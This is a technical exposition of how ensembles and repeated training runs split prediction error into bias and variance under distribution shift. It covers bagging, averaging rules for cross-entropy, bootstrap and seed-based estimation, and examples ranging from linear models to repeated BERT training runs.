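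Averaging over seeds also reduces the variance that comes from the interaction between seeds and data. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) studies random-feature networks like those of Adlam and Pennington, whose variance peaks near the size at which they can just fit the training data. Averaging ten differently initialised networks trained on the same data suppressed the peaks in the variance from initialisation and from label noise. Deep ensembles as a rule leave data variance in place, but the label-noise peak probably shrank because a network's response to noisy labels depends partly on its initial weights, and averaging over seeds removes that part.

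Least-squares regression has no random seed, so there are no seeds to average over. In *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction*, Chen, Jiang and Zhang (2026) average linear models of increasing size, all fitted to one dataset. For a single correctly specified model with fewer inputs than training examples, the error beyond label noise approaches σ²c/(1 − c) in large problems, where σ² is the noise variance and c is the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. This excess equals σ² at c = 0.5 and 99σ² at c = 0.99. With equal weights, the ensemble's error still peaked, because the average included the models near c = 1. Giving those models smaller weights flattened the peak.

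Some researchers split the variation in the error rather than in the predictions. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026), for example, uses an analysis of variance to divide differences in overall error between initialisation and training data. This split does not show how much averaging would help. On training set A, the two seeds predict 12 and 8 when the true value is 10, so both have a squared error of 4. The error does not vary between seeds, but averaging the two predictions would remove the error completely.

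### Why bagging leaves some data variance

Bagging is meant to reduce data variance by training each member on a different bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the original dataset. But all the samples come from that one dataset, so any chance peculiarity in it is likely to appear in most of them.

The argument for deep ensembles applies here with one change. Once we fix the original dataset, the members are independent because their resamples and seeds are. Averaging removes the variance due to resampling and seeds, but leaves the variance of the fully bagged prediction across possible original datasets. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* makes the same point through the covariance term, which disappears if the members' datasets are independent. Splitting the original data into separate parts would make them independent, but each member would train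 on fewer examples.

The simplest case is estimating a population mean from 100 observations. If the population variance is 100, the sample mean has a variance of 1. The mean of one bootstrap sample has a variance of 1.99, of which 1 comes from the original sample and 0.99 from resampling. Bagging averages over very many bootstrap samples, which removes only the 0.99 that resampling added and gives back the original sample mean.

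Averaging removes more variance from methods that react strongly to small changes in the training data, such as decision trees. On a dataset of Californian house prices, Wood and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.47 for one tree of depth 8 and 0.35 for a bagged ensemble of 30. The fully bagged prediction changes more smoothly with the data than a single tree's, so it can have lower data variance.

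Wood and colleagues also found that in large ensembles, disagreement among the members cancelled nearly all of the measured variance, so the remaining error was almost entirely bias. This does not show that bagging removed the data variance, because each repeated trial used a random 90% of the same dataset. Any two trials therefore shared about 90% of their examples, and most of the data variance would have been counted as bias.

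### Two averaging rules for cross-entropy

For classifiers, the result also depends on what we average. Averaging log-probabilities keeps the bias, while averaging probabilities can raise or lower it. Gupta and colleagues also prove that neither rule can raise the variance. Their proofs assume that the ensemble members are independent draws from the same procedure, as they are when the training set is fixed and only the seed changes.

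Averaging log-probabilities leaves the bias unchanged because the central prediction for cross-entropy is itself an average of logits. An ensemble has the same mean logits as a single model, so its central prediction is also the same. The variance cannot rise because the KL divergence from the central prediction to a model is a convex function of the model's logits. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function, so the divergence for the averaged logits is at most the members' mean divergence.

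Averaging probabilities cannot increase the variance, which is the smallest expected divergence KL(z ‖ p) that any fixed distribution z can achieve. The divergence is convex in the probabilities p, so for every z the ensemble's expected divergence is at most that of a single model, and the same holds for the minimum over z. But the z that achieves the minimum may be different for the ensemble, and then the bias changes.

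The two models from the previous section, which predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), show this. If we draw two members at random and average them, half of the time the ensemble contains one of each model, and otherwise the same model twice. Log-probability averaging keeps the central prediction at (0.75, 0.25), while probability averaging moves it to about (0.726, 0.274).

| Nats, rounded | One model | Log-probability averaging | Probability averaging |
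|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Bias if A is correct | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| Bias if B is correct | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.294 |
| Expected loss if A is correct | 0.399 | 0.343 | 0.378 |
| Expected loss if B is correct | 1.498 | 1.442 | 1.351 |

Both rules remove about half the variance. Probability averaging also makes the central prediction less confident, which raises the bias if A is correct and lowers it if B is correct. Wood and colleagues point out that any rise in bias is smaller than the fall in variance, because the total loss never exceeds the members' average.

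Gupta and colleagues tested both rules on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They trained 28-layer wide residual networks (WRN-28-10) and drew 20 ensembles of each size. The variance fell by similar amounts under the two rules. The bias stayed almost constant with log-probability averaging but fell with probability averaging, which therefore had the lower cross-entropy on both datasets. Even so, the variance fell much more than the bias.

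This is evidence that probability averaging can have an advantage in practice, but not that it always will. The direction of the change depends on the labels, and these test sets had the same distribution as the training data. Bias and variance were also estimated for one fixed training set, so the bias estimate includes data variance, and the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

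### Mixing architectures

Ensembles whose members have different architectures can reduce the bias under either rule. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and one architecture has a mean prediction of 14 and another a mean of 8. Their squared biases are 16 and 4, which average 10. An ensemble with equal shares of both has a mean prediction of 11 and a squared bias of 1. The difference of 9 is the average squared distance of the two means from 11. Wood and colleagues call this difference the disparity. They prove that, for any Bregman divergence, it lowers the ensemble's bias below the members' average if the ensemble combines predictions with the type of average that matches the divergence.

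If we choose each member's architecture at random, the disparity also appears as extra variance. A single random member still has a squared bias of 1, but its variance is 9 higher than the average variance within each architecture. The total is unchanged, but averaging can now reduce the part that moved from bias to variance.

Gupta and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-100 with networks of 28, 40 and 52 layers, using probability averaging. Ensembles of mixed depth had much lower bias and somewhat higher variance than ensembles of a single depth. The mixed-depth ensembles also had lower cross-entropy than 40-layer ensembles with about the same number of parameters. Mixing widths also lowered the bias and raised the variance, but the loss was about the same as for a fixed width with a similar number of parameters. Varying regularisation and other training settings again lowered the bias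 and raised the variance. These estimates come from only five ensembles at a time, repeated two or three times.

Mixing architectures does not guarantee a lower bias than the best one has alone. If the two means were 14 and 12, the mixed ensemble would have a squared bias of 9, compared with 4 for the better architecture. If a shift leads all architectures to make the same mistake, for example because they all rely on colour, their means are equal and the disparity is zero.

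### Guarantees under any shift

If a loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the members' losses. This follows from Jensen's inequality and is the most general guarantee for ensembles. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) lists squared error, absolute error, cross-entropy and the Brier score among the convex losses. The inequality holds for every input and label, so it holds for any test distribution, including one with a correlation shift. For cross-entropy, it holds under both averaging rules.

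It compares the ensemble with a randomly chosen member, and therefore also with the worst member. It does not guarantee that the ensemble will beat the best member. In the earlier example, the models that predict 12 and 8 both do better than the average.

Mattei and Garreau also prove that the expected convex loss never rises as the ensemble grows if the members are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. An average of M predictions is also the average of the M smaller ensembles that each leave out one member. By Jensen's inequality, its loss is at most the mean loss of those smaller ensembles, which all have the same expected loss because the members are exchangeable.

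If the members are not exchangeable, adding one can increase the ensemble's variance. Suppose two independent models each have variance V = 20, so their average has variance 10. Adding a copy of the first model gives that model two thirds of the weight and raises the variance to about 11.1.

An ensemble can be less accurate than its average member, because 0-1 error is not convex. Suppose there are two labels and, at some input, each model independently picks the wrong one with probability 0.6. A majority vote of three models is wrong with probability 0.648, a vote of five with probability 0.683, and the error approaches 1 as the ensemble grows. If each model is wrong with probability 0.4 instead, the error falls to 0.352 with three models and 0.317 with five.

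Mattei and Garreau observed both effects in a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. Their ensembles averaged predictions from one trained network with different units randomly switched off. As they added predictions, accuracy rose on images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on the others. Accuracy over all images showed no clear trend. The cross-entropy fell in both groups.

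A shift can change the balance between these groups. If each member has a 60% chance of error on half the inputs and a 40% chance on the other half, a majority vote is 50% accurate for every odd number of members. If a shift makes the inputs with a 60% chance of error more common, accuracy falls as the ensemble grows.

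## How can variance on shifted inputs be measured by retraining?

To measure variance, we train the same kind of model many times and compare the predictions on a fixed, shifted test set, so that only the training changes between trials. We can reuse the trained models on any number of test sets. For example, Yang and colleagues trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and measured bias and variance on both the ordinary test images and CIFAR-10-C, a version with 15 types of corruption such as blur and noise.

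### The bootstrap procedure

Researchers can rarely collect a new training set for every trial. In the bootstrap, they resample the one they have:

1. Draw n examples at random, with replacement, from the n examples in the source training set.
2. Train a model on this sample.
3. Record the model's predictions for every input in the shifted test set.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are B models. Each repetition is one bootstrap trial.
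5. For each test input, form the central prediction from the B predictions. This is the ordinary mean for squared error and the normalised geometric mean for cross-entropy.
6. Average the models' divergences from the central prediction, first over models and then over test inputs. The result is the variance.
7. Average the losses of the same B models on the test labels and subtract the variance. The remainder is the bias, including any label noise.

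Only step 7 needs labels for the shifted data. The procedure relies on resamples differing from the training set in roughly the way that training sets differ from the source distribution.

The measured variance includes seed variance if every trial uses a new seed, and it can depend heavily on the chosen seed if all trials share one. In the earlier example with training sets A and B, seed 1 gives predictions of 12 and 16, a variance of 4, while seed 2 gives 8 and 20, a variance of 36. Redrawing both the training set and the seed gives a total variance of 20.

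Training with several seeds on each bootstrap sample separates the variance due to resampling from the variance due to seeds. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, did this with ten samples and ten seeds per sample, or four of each on the large ImageNet dataset. They measured disagreement by mutual information (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) instead of the variance around the geometric mean. Across four datasets of photographs, skin lesions and news articles, resampling contributed 0.21 to 0.55 times as much disagreement as seeds did.

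These ratios are probably too high, because an average over N seeds still contains 1/N of the seed variance, which then looks like an effect of the data. For squared error, using N samples with N seeds each adds 1/N to the ratio. If mutual information behaves similarly, the ImageNet figure of 0.50 would fall to about 0.25. That would strengthen Jain and Bates's conclusion that seeds matter more than data, although they did not test it on shifted inputs.

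The measured variance also depends on what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed a model's initial weights but not the order of its training examples. The paper treats the measured spread as a lower bound on the full seed variance. This is correct on average over possible orders, but a single order could give a larger spread, as seed 2 did above.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the two sources of variance in small language models, with five models for each setting. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances added, the standard deviation with both changed would be about 0.0105. Changing either source alone therefore seems to produce most of the variation seen when both change, though five models give only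 a rough estimate.

### Other uses of the bootstrap

Many papers put error bars on a test score with a bootstrap, which resamples the test examples and recomputes the score without retraining the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that these error bars show how a result might change with different test questions, but not with another training run.

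A study can report both kinds of uncertainty together. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), which tests deepfake detectors, averages each score over three training seeds and calculates its standard error as

SE² = V_boot + s²/3

Here V_boot is the variance across 2,000 resamples of the test participants' recordings, and s² is the variance of the score between seeds. Both terms describe an overall score, whereas the variance in the bias-variance split describes predictions for individual inputs.

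A third kind of bootstrap resamples the trained members of an ensemble. Lopes (2019), in *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap*, draws t classifiers with replacement from an ensemble of t, combines their votes and estimates the error rate. Repeating this shows how much the ensemble's error would vary across retrainings on the same data. The method requires no retraining, but it leaves out data variance because the training set stays fixed.

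### Seeds, bootstrap samples and disjoint splits

The two main alternatives to the bootstrap are to keep the whole training set and change only the seed, or to split the training set into separate parts and train one model on each. The three methods estimate different things. In the earlier example, the "model" is the mean of 100 observations from a population with a variance of 100. The table shows the average result of each method over many trials.

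| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changing only the seed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bootstrap samples | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Two halves of 50 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Calculating a mean involves no random seed, so the seed-only method finds no variance and counts all the error as bias. Gupta and colleagues prove that for any Bregman divergence, this method counts exactly the data variance as bias, however many seeds we use.

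Changing only the seed is still the right method if the training set is fixed. Gupta and colleagues note that standard benchmarks have a fixed training set, as do many deployed systems even when their test distribution shifts.

The bootstrap estimates the variance nearly correctly in this example. But it counts the chance error that all the resamples share as bias, and the total error is too high because each bootstrap mean is a worse estimate than the original mean.

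The two halves are independent, so this method correctly finds no bias. Its variance of 2 is correct for a mean of 50 observations but too high for a mean of 100. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues found that bias rose as well as variance when they trained on fewer images, so estimates from splits are probably too high for a network trained on the full set. Gupta and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the network should also be smaller to suit the smaller training set.

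Yang and colleagues used disjoint splits throughout. For squared error, they cut CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into two random halves, trained a network on each and measured how far apart the predictions were. They averaged the results over three random splits, so they trained six networks for each network width. They calculated the bias by subtracting the variance from the average loss.

For cross-entropy, they divided the data into five parts of 10,000 images and trained a network on each part, repeating this for four random splits to get 20 networks. They took the normalised geometric mean of all 20 predictions as the central prediction and averaged the KL divergences from it. Using several splits makes the estimate less dependent on any single division of the data, but the extra networks are not fully independent because every split reuses the same images.

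### Missing examples in bootstrap samples

A bootstrap sample draws n times with replacement from n training examples. The probability that it misses a particular example is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n, so it contains about 63% of the distinct examples, some more than once. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) gives this as a reason bootstrapping can make ensembles of neural networks worse, and trains every member on the full dataset instead.

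Later experiments also found that bootstrapping made ensembles worse. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* reports errors about 3% to 40% higher for bootstrapped ensembles than for ordinary deep ensembles on eight regression datasets. In *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), bootstrapped ensembles did worse in every experiment. Both papers attribute the worse results to the training examples that each bootstrap sample leaves out.

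This may not be the whole explanation, because Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler baselines. Different seeds may already make the networks disagree, so that resampling adds little. This would fit the results of Jain and Bates.

An ensemble that predicts poorly can still be useful for measuring variance, as long as the bootstrap trials vary about as much as models trained on new data would. However, bootstrapping leaves out some examples, so the trials show the variation among models trained on less varied data. Jain and Bates avoid leaving examples out by giving every example a random positive weight, which they suggest suits neural networks better.

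The number of distinct examples also varies slightly between bootstrap samples. For 50,000 training examples, it averages about 31,600, with a standard deviation of about 70. Peng (2025), in *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*, tested whether this variation matters for ensembles of decision trees by resampling until each sample had a fixed number of distinct examples. Over 100 seeds, the average result differed significantly in only 6 of 57 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 3. In 4 of those 6, three seeds would have suggested a difference in the opposite direction.

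### Correcting the bootstrap by resampling twice

Gupta and colleagues describe a way to correct bootstrap estimates. They draw B bootstrap samples from the training set, then draw B further samples from each of those, and train a model on every sample. The second round shows how much resampling distorts the estimate, and they assume that the first round caused the same proportional distortion. If b₁ is the bias measured in the first round and b₂ the average bias measured in the second, the corrected bias is

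b₀ = b₁ × b₁/b₂

The same correction applies to the variance. In the example of the population mean, the average variance is 0.99 in the first round and 0.9801 in the second, so the corrected variance is exactly 1. The bias is 1 in the first round and 1.99 in the second, so the corrected bias is about 0.5, only halfway from 1 to the true value of 0.

The correction requires B + B² training runs, which is 110 for B = 10 and 420 for B = 20, and each run could itself involve training an ensemble. Each second-round sample also contains only about 47% of the original distinct examples.

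Gupta and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 50 parts of 1,000 images, and separately into 20 parts of 2,500. They used each part as an independent training set for wide residual networks, then compared networks across parts to get the true bias and variance for training sets of that size. Finally, they checked how close seed-only and bootstrap estimates came to these values.

For both sizes, the bootstrap estimates were much more accurate than the seed-only ones, but both methods understated the variance and overstated the bias. A study using either method could therefore conclude too easily that most of an error is bias and that a larger ensemble would not help.

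The bootstrap estimated bias more accurately than variance, so Gupta and colleagues suggest that practitioners may prefer to calculate variance by subtracting the bootstrap bias from the total error. This would not work for every learning procedure. In the population mean example, the bootstrap estimate of variance is accurate, but its estimate of bias is far too high.

The experiment used small training sets and ordinary test images. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, the true values are unknown because there are no other independent sets of that size. The proof about seed-only estimates holds under any shift, but the experiment does not show how accurate the bootstrap is on shifted inputs.

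### Errors from too few trials

With only a few models, the measured variance is too low even if their training sets are independent, because the models' predictions are closer to their own mean than to the true central prediction. For squared error, the average squared distance of N independent models from their mean is expected to be V(1 − 1/N), where V is the true variance. Dividing the sum of squared distances by N − 1 instead of N corrects this exactly.

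For example, the shifted input with possible predictions 12, 16, 8 and 20 has a variance of 20. Estimates of that variance from two models drawn at random average 10 without the correction and 20 with it. Subtracting the corrected average from the expected loss of 36 gives the correct squared bias of 16.

Individual estimates can still be far off. If the true value is 10 and the two models predict 12 and 8, their average squared error is 4 and the corrected variance is 8, so the estimated squared bias is −4. Such errors largely cancel when the estimates are averaged over many test inputs and splits. Yang and colleagues checked this by estimating bias and variance separately on two portions of their training data. Averaged over network widths, the two bias estimates differed by about 0.65% and the two variance estimates by about 3.15%.

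For cross-entropy, the average shortfall equals the expected KL divergence from the true central prediction to the estimated one. For squared error, the average shortfall is always V/N, so we can correct it without knowing anything else about the models. The cross-entropy shortfall has no such fixed relation to the variance.

Suppose 90% of training runs produce a model that predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other 10% produce one that predicts (0.01, 0.99). The true variance is 0.445 nats. The estimate from two randomly drawn models averages 0.291, which is too low. The N − 1 correction would double this to 0.581, which is too high.

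Yang and colleagues could not find an unbiased estimator of variance for cross-entropy, and no estimator can be unbiased for every learning procedure. Suppose training produces one model with probability s and another model otherwise. The average value of any estimate based on N models is then a polynomial in s of degree at most N. The variance contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials in s, which is not a polynomial, so the average estimate cannot equal the variance for every s.

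Researchers train more models until the estimate stabilizes. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of random splits from one to four, the measured variance rose and the measured bias fell. Gupta and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 parts and found that the estimates began to converge only when they used at least 10 of them.

### Variance over a language model's sampled outputs

Training a large language model dozens of times would be extremely expensive. Hägele and colleagues instead measure how much one trained model's answers vary. For multiple-choice questions, they use 10 sets of worked examples in the prompt and sample three answers with each set, which gives 30 answers per question. They split the error into bias and variance with the same formulas used for retrained models.

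Unlike bootstrap trials, repeatedly sampling answers from one trained model does not show how much the model depends on its training data. If a language model gives the same wrong answer 30 times, the whole error counts as bias, even if a second training run would have produced a model that answers correctly.

Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and the bias did not change. Samples from a fixed model are independent, so averaging enough of them brings the sampling variance close to zero. But they share the same weights, so any error due to chance in the model's training remains.

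Cross-entropy causes another difficulty if a model gives a single letter as its answer, because all the other options then have a probability of zero. To avoid infinite values, Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to each probability and rescale. If half the answers are A and half are B, this gives a variance of 13.1 nats, while adding 10⁻⁶ would give 6.2, so the absolute values depend on an arbitrary choice of constant. The paper mainly reports variance as a share of the total error, and finds similar patterns with the Brier score, which does not have this problem.

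With smaller models, researchers can measure variation between training seeds and variation between repeated runs with the same weights in one experiment. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trains game-playing agents with 30 seeds, runs each agent several times on the same maps, and uses a statistical model to separate the two kinds of variation. If each agent had played each map only once, the randomness of a single run would have made agents from different seeds look more different than they are.

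## Does a shift in the data raise the bias or the variance?

A shift can raise the bias, the variance or both. If the relation between input and label changes, the extra error is mostly bias. New kinds of input usually raise both terms, in proportions that depend on the learning procedure, the loss and what we redraw between training runs. When Yang and colleagues measured both terms on corrupted images, most of the added error was bias. But in other experiments, models trained with different seeds sometimes had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data and very different accuracy on shifted data.

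### A linear example

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), and the true weights are (1, 1). The training set is one noiseless example, the input (1, 0) with label 1. Each training run starts from random weights with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the matching coordinate of the training input, so w₁ moves to 1 and w₂ keeps its random starting value.

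At the input (1, 2), the correct answer is 3, but a trained model predicts 1 + 2w₂. These predictions have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and the squared bias is (3 − 1)² = 4. The expected squared error is 8 for one model, 5 for an average of four and 4 for a very large ensemble.

| Test input | Correct answer | Mean prediction | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
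| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0) after a correlation shift | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The inputs (3, 0) and (1, 2) are equally far from the training input, but (3, 0) causes no error because it differs only in a direction that the training data covers. In the last row, the correct answer at (1, 0) changes to −1 at test time. Every model still predicts 1, so all of the error is bias.

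The same argument works for any number of weights and training examples. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. We can split a test input x into a part that is itself a combination of the training inputs and a part x⊥ at right angles to all of them. Training makes the prediction for the first part correct. It never changes the contribution of x⊥, which still depends on the initial weights w₀. If w* stands for the true weights, the error of one model is

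f(x) − w*·x = (w₀ − w*)·x⊥

If the initial weights have mean 0 and variance α², the expected squared error of an average of M models is

(w*·x⊥)² + α²‖x⊥‖²/M

The variance of one model is therefore the initial variance times the squared length of x⊥, the part of the input outside the span of the training inputs. In the example, x⊥ is (0, 2), so the variance is 1 × 4 = 4. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this formula and tests it on models with 60 weights and 20 training examples. Over a wide range of initial scales, the variance among 256 trained models matched the formula with a median relative error of 1.9%.

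Both terms depend on x⊥, but only the bias depends on the true weights. At (1, 2), the variance is 4 whatever the true second weight is, while the squared bias is 0 if that weight is 0 and 400 if it is 10. When we average over true weights with mean 0 and variance τ², the squared bias is τ²‖x⊥‖². A shift into directions the training data does not cover then raises the squared bias and the variance in the fixed ratio τ² to α².

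This ratio depends partly on how the model is trained. With an initial variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the variance at (1, 2) falls from 4 to 0.04, while the squared bias stays at 4. Even a tiny amount of weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, eventually shrinks w₂ to zero in every run, which leaves no seed variance and a squared bias of about 4. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and found that its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 percentage points.

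Noisy training labels add data variance. If the label in the example has a noise variance of 0.25, w₁ moves to the noisy label instead of to exactly 1. At (3, 0), the data variance is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and the seed variance is zero. At (1, 2), the data variance is 0.25 and the seed variance is 4. A deep ensemble would remove most of the variance at (1, 2) but none of it at (3, 0).

### Bias from changed labels and unseen inputs

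Ramé and colleagues derive a more general account of the bias for squared error. Let f_S(x) be the correct answer under the training distribution, f_T(x) the correct answer under the test distribution, and m(x) the central prediction. At an input that the training distribution can produce,

f_T − m = (f_T − f_S) + (f_S − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross-product. Inputs that the training distribution cannot produce need a separate term, because f_S is undefined there. The squared bias is the sum of these four terms, each weighted by how often the inputs occur in the test distribution.

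| Source of bias | Contribution at one input |
|---|---|
| Correlation shift | (f_T − f_S)² |
| Bias on familiar inputs | (f_S − m)² |
| Interaction of these two | 2(f_T − f_S)(f_S − m) |
| Unseen inputs | (f_T − m)² |

Ramé and colleagues then assume that the central prediction is nearly correct at every input the training distribution can produce. This removes both the interaction and the bias on familiar inputs, leaving only correlation shift and unseen inputs. For the green 7 in Colored MNIST, correlation shift accounts for all of the squared bias, which is about 0.48.

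They consider the assumption reasonable for a large network trained on a large, representative dataset. But it requires more than a low average error, because it must also hold for rare inputs. Suppose 99% of the training images are photographs, on which the squared bias is 0, and 1% are sketches, on which it is 1. The average squared bias is 0.01 on the training distribution but 1 on a test set of only sketches, even though neither the labels nor the range of possible inputs has changed.

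The interaction can also cancel the contribution from correlation shift. If the correct answer falls from 1 to 0.6 and the central prediction is 0.8, the squared bias is 0.04 before and after the shift. Correlation shift adds 0.16, but the interaction subtracts 0.16, leaving only the 0.04 from bias on familiar inputs. Real networks can have considerable bias on familiar inputs. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, bias was larger than variance even on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

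Ramé and colleagues summarise their analysis by linking bias to correlation shift and variance to covariate shift, but in their formula unseen inputs, which are a form of covariate shift, also contribute to the bias. If all the training images are photographs, a test set of sketches consists of unseen inputs, much like (1, 2) in the linear example. They suggest that suitable pretraining could help by giving photographs and sketches similar internal representations, so that sketches are no longer unseen inputs to the classifier.

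### Variance from dissimilar inputs

For the variance, Ramé and colleagues assume that the network is in the kernel regime. In this regime a very wide network changes so little during training that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are to the network, in the sense of how much training on one affects the prediction for the other. The formula for the variance comes from Gaussian processes, a family of probability distributions over functions:

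V(x) = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K_S⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, and K_S contains the similarities among the training inputs. In the linear example, the kernel is the dot product. At (1, 2), K(x, x) is 5 and the similarity to the training input is 1, so the variance is 5 − 1 = 4, as before. At (3, 0), the variance is 9 − 9 = 0.

Ramé and colleagues simplify this by assuming that every training input has the same similarity λ to itself and almost none to the others. The average variance over the test inputs is then approximately

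(n/2λ) MMD² + A − (n/2λ)B

where n is the number of training examples. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between the training and test inputs, which here uses the squared kernel. A is the average of K(x, x) over the test inputs, and B is the average squared similarity between different test inputs. Only the MMD depends on the training inputs, so for a given test set the variance rises as the training inputs become less similar to it.

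The result holds the training set fixed, so it does not concern data variance, and bootstrap trials would not test it.

The proof also holds the initial weights fixed, which is a more serious problem. In the linear example, all the variance comes from the initial weights. Runs that started from the same weights would all end with the same prediction, whatever the order of the training examples. The true variance would then be zero, but the formula still gives 4. In a linear model, the formula describes the variance we get by redrawing the initial weights. The networks that Ramé and colleagues average in practice share their initial weights but differ in learning rate, dropout and other settings that the formula leaves out.

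The assumption that training inputs hardly resemble each other also makes it difficult to explain how a shift raises the variance. A new input from the training distribution would usually resemble none of them either, so its variance would already be close to its maximum, K(x, x). A shift could then hardly raise the variance unless K(x, x) itself increased. The original formula for V(x) does not need this assumption, and it supports the main idea that similarity to the training inputs lowers the variance. Ramé and colleagues also sketch an extension to training inputs that form clusters, which is more realistic because new inputs from the training distribution would usually fall near one of the clusters.

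Even with all these assumptions, the result gives a formula only for the variance. The bias from unseen inputs can grow at the same time, so the result does not show that variance is larger than bias under covariate shift.

### Exact results for random features

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) calculates the bias and variance exactly for a random-feature network whose output layer is trained by ridge regression. The inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, and the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The formulas hold in the limit where the numbers of input features, hidden units and training examples all grow in fixed proportion. A covariate shift changes the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction, but leaves the linear function unchanged.

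The effect of a shift depends on how much the test inputs vary along each of the training inputs' main directions of variation. Tripuraneni and colleagues use this to derive a partial ordering of shifts. If two shifts can be compared under this ordering and the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the ordering determines which has the higher bias and total error. Some shifts lower the error, which fits the linear example, where test inputs like (3, 0) would be easier than inputs like (1, 2).

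These results test Ramé and colleagues' small-bias assumption. A multivariate normal distribution of this kind can produce any input, so there are no unseen inputs, and the relation of input to label never changes. The assumption therefore implies that the bias should stay close to zero. In the exact results, the bias can rise or fall with the shift, because the model has some bias on familiar inputs and the shift changes how often each input occurs.

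Tripuraneni and colleagues count the training inputs, the label noise and the random hidden weights as sources of variance, so the changes in bias do not come from holding one of them fixed. They prove that once the network has more hidden units than training examples, adding units never raises the bias, the variance or the total error, as long as the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged. When a shift changes the scale, the bias can go up and down as the network grows.

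If we choose the regularisation strength using the shifted distribution, the calculated error never rises as the network grows, but it can still peak at an intermediate size if we use the training distribution instead. Some of the error under a shift may therefore come from a regularisation strength that suits only the training distribution.

### Bias and variance on corrupted images

Yang and colleagues applied their method of disjoint halves to ResNet34, a 34-layer image classifier, using squared error. Both bias and variance were higher on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C than on the ordinary test images. Bias made up most of the total error and most of the increase.

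This is consistent with the formulas of Ramé and colleagues. Adding noise or blur to an image doesn't change its label, but a badly corrupted image is effectively an unseen input for a network trained on clean ones, and unseen inputs can raise the bias. Some of the measured bias could also be label noise.

The two models in each split had separate training data, so this bias probably includes little of the variance that comes from the choice of training data. An experiment that changed only the seed would have counted that variance as bias.

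Yang and colleagues also compared networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers. On the corrupted images, as on the ordinary ones, deeper networks generally had lower bias and higher variance. The fall in bias outweighed the rise in variance, so the deeper networks had a lower test error. One learning procedure can therefore be less consistent than another on shifted data and still make better predictions.

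### Models that differ only in their seed

Language models provide a stronger example of seed variance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same dataset to decide whether one sentence implies another, starting each time from the same pretrained weights. Only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples changed between runs.

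On new examples from the same source as the training data, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set that exposes simple shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

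The next table shows the accuracy of the 100 models on four kinds of sentence pair where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Kind of sentence pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence made active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

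The runs differed widely on the first three kinds, but nearly all failed on passive sentences. One test set can therefore contain some inputs with high variance and others where almost all the error is bias.

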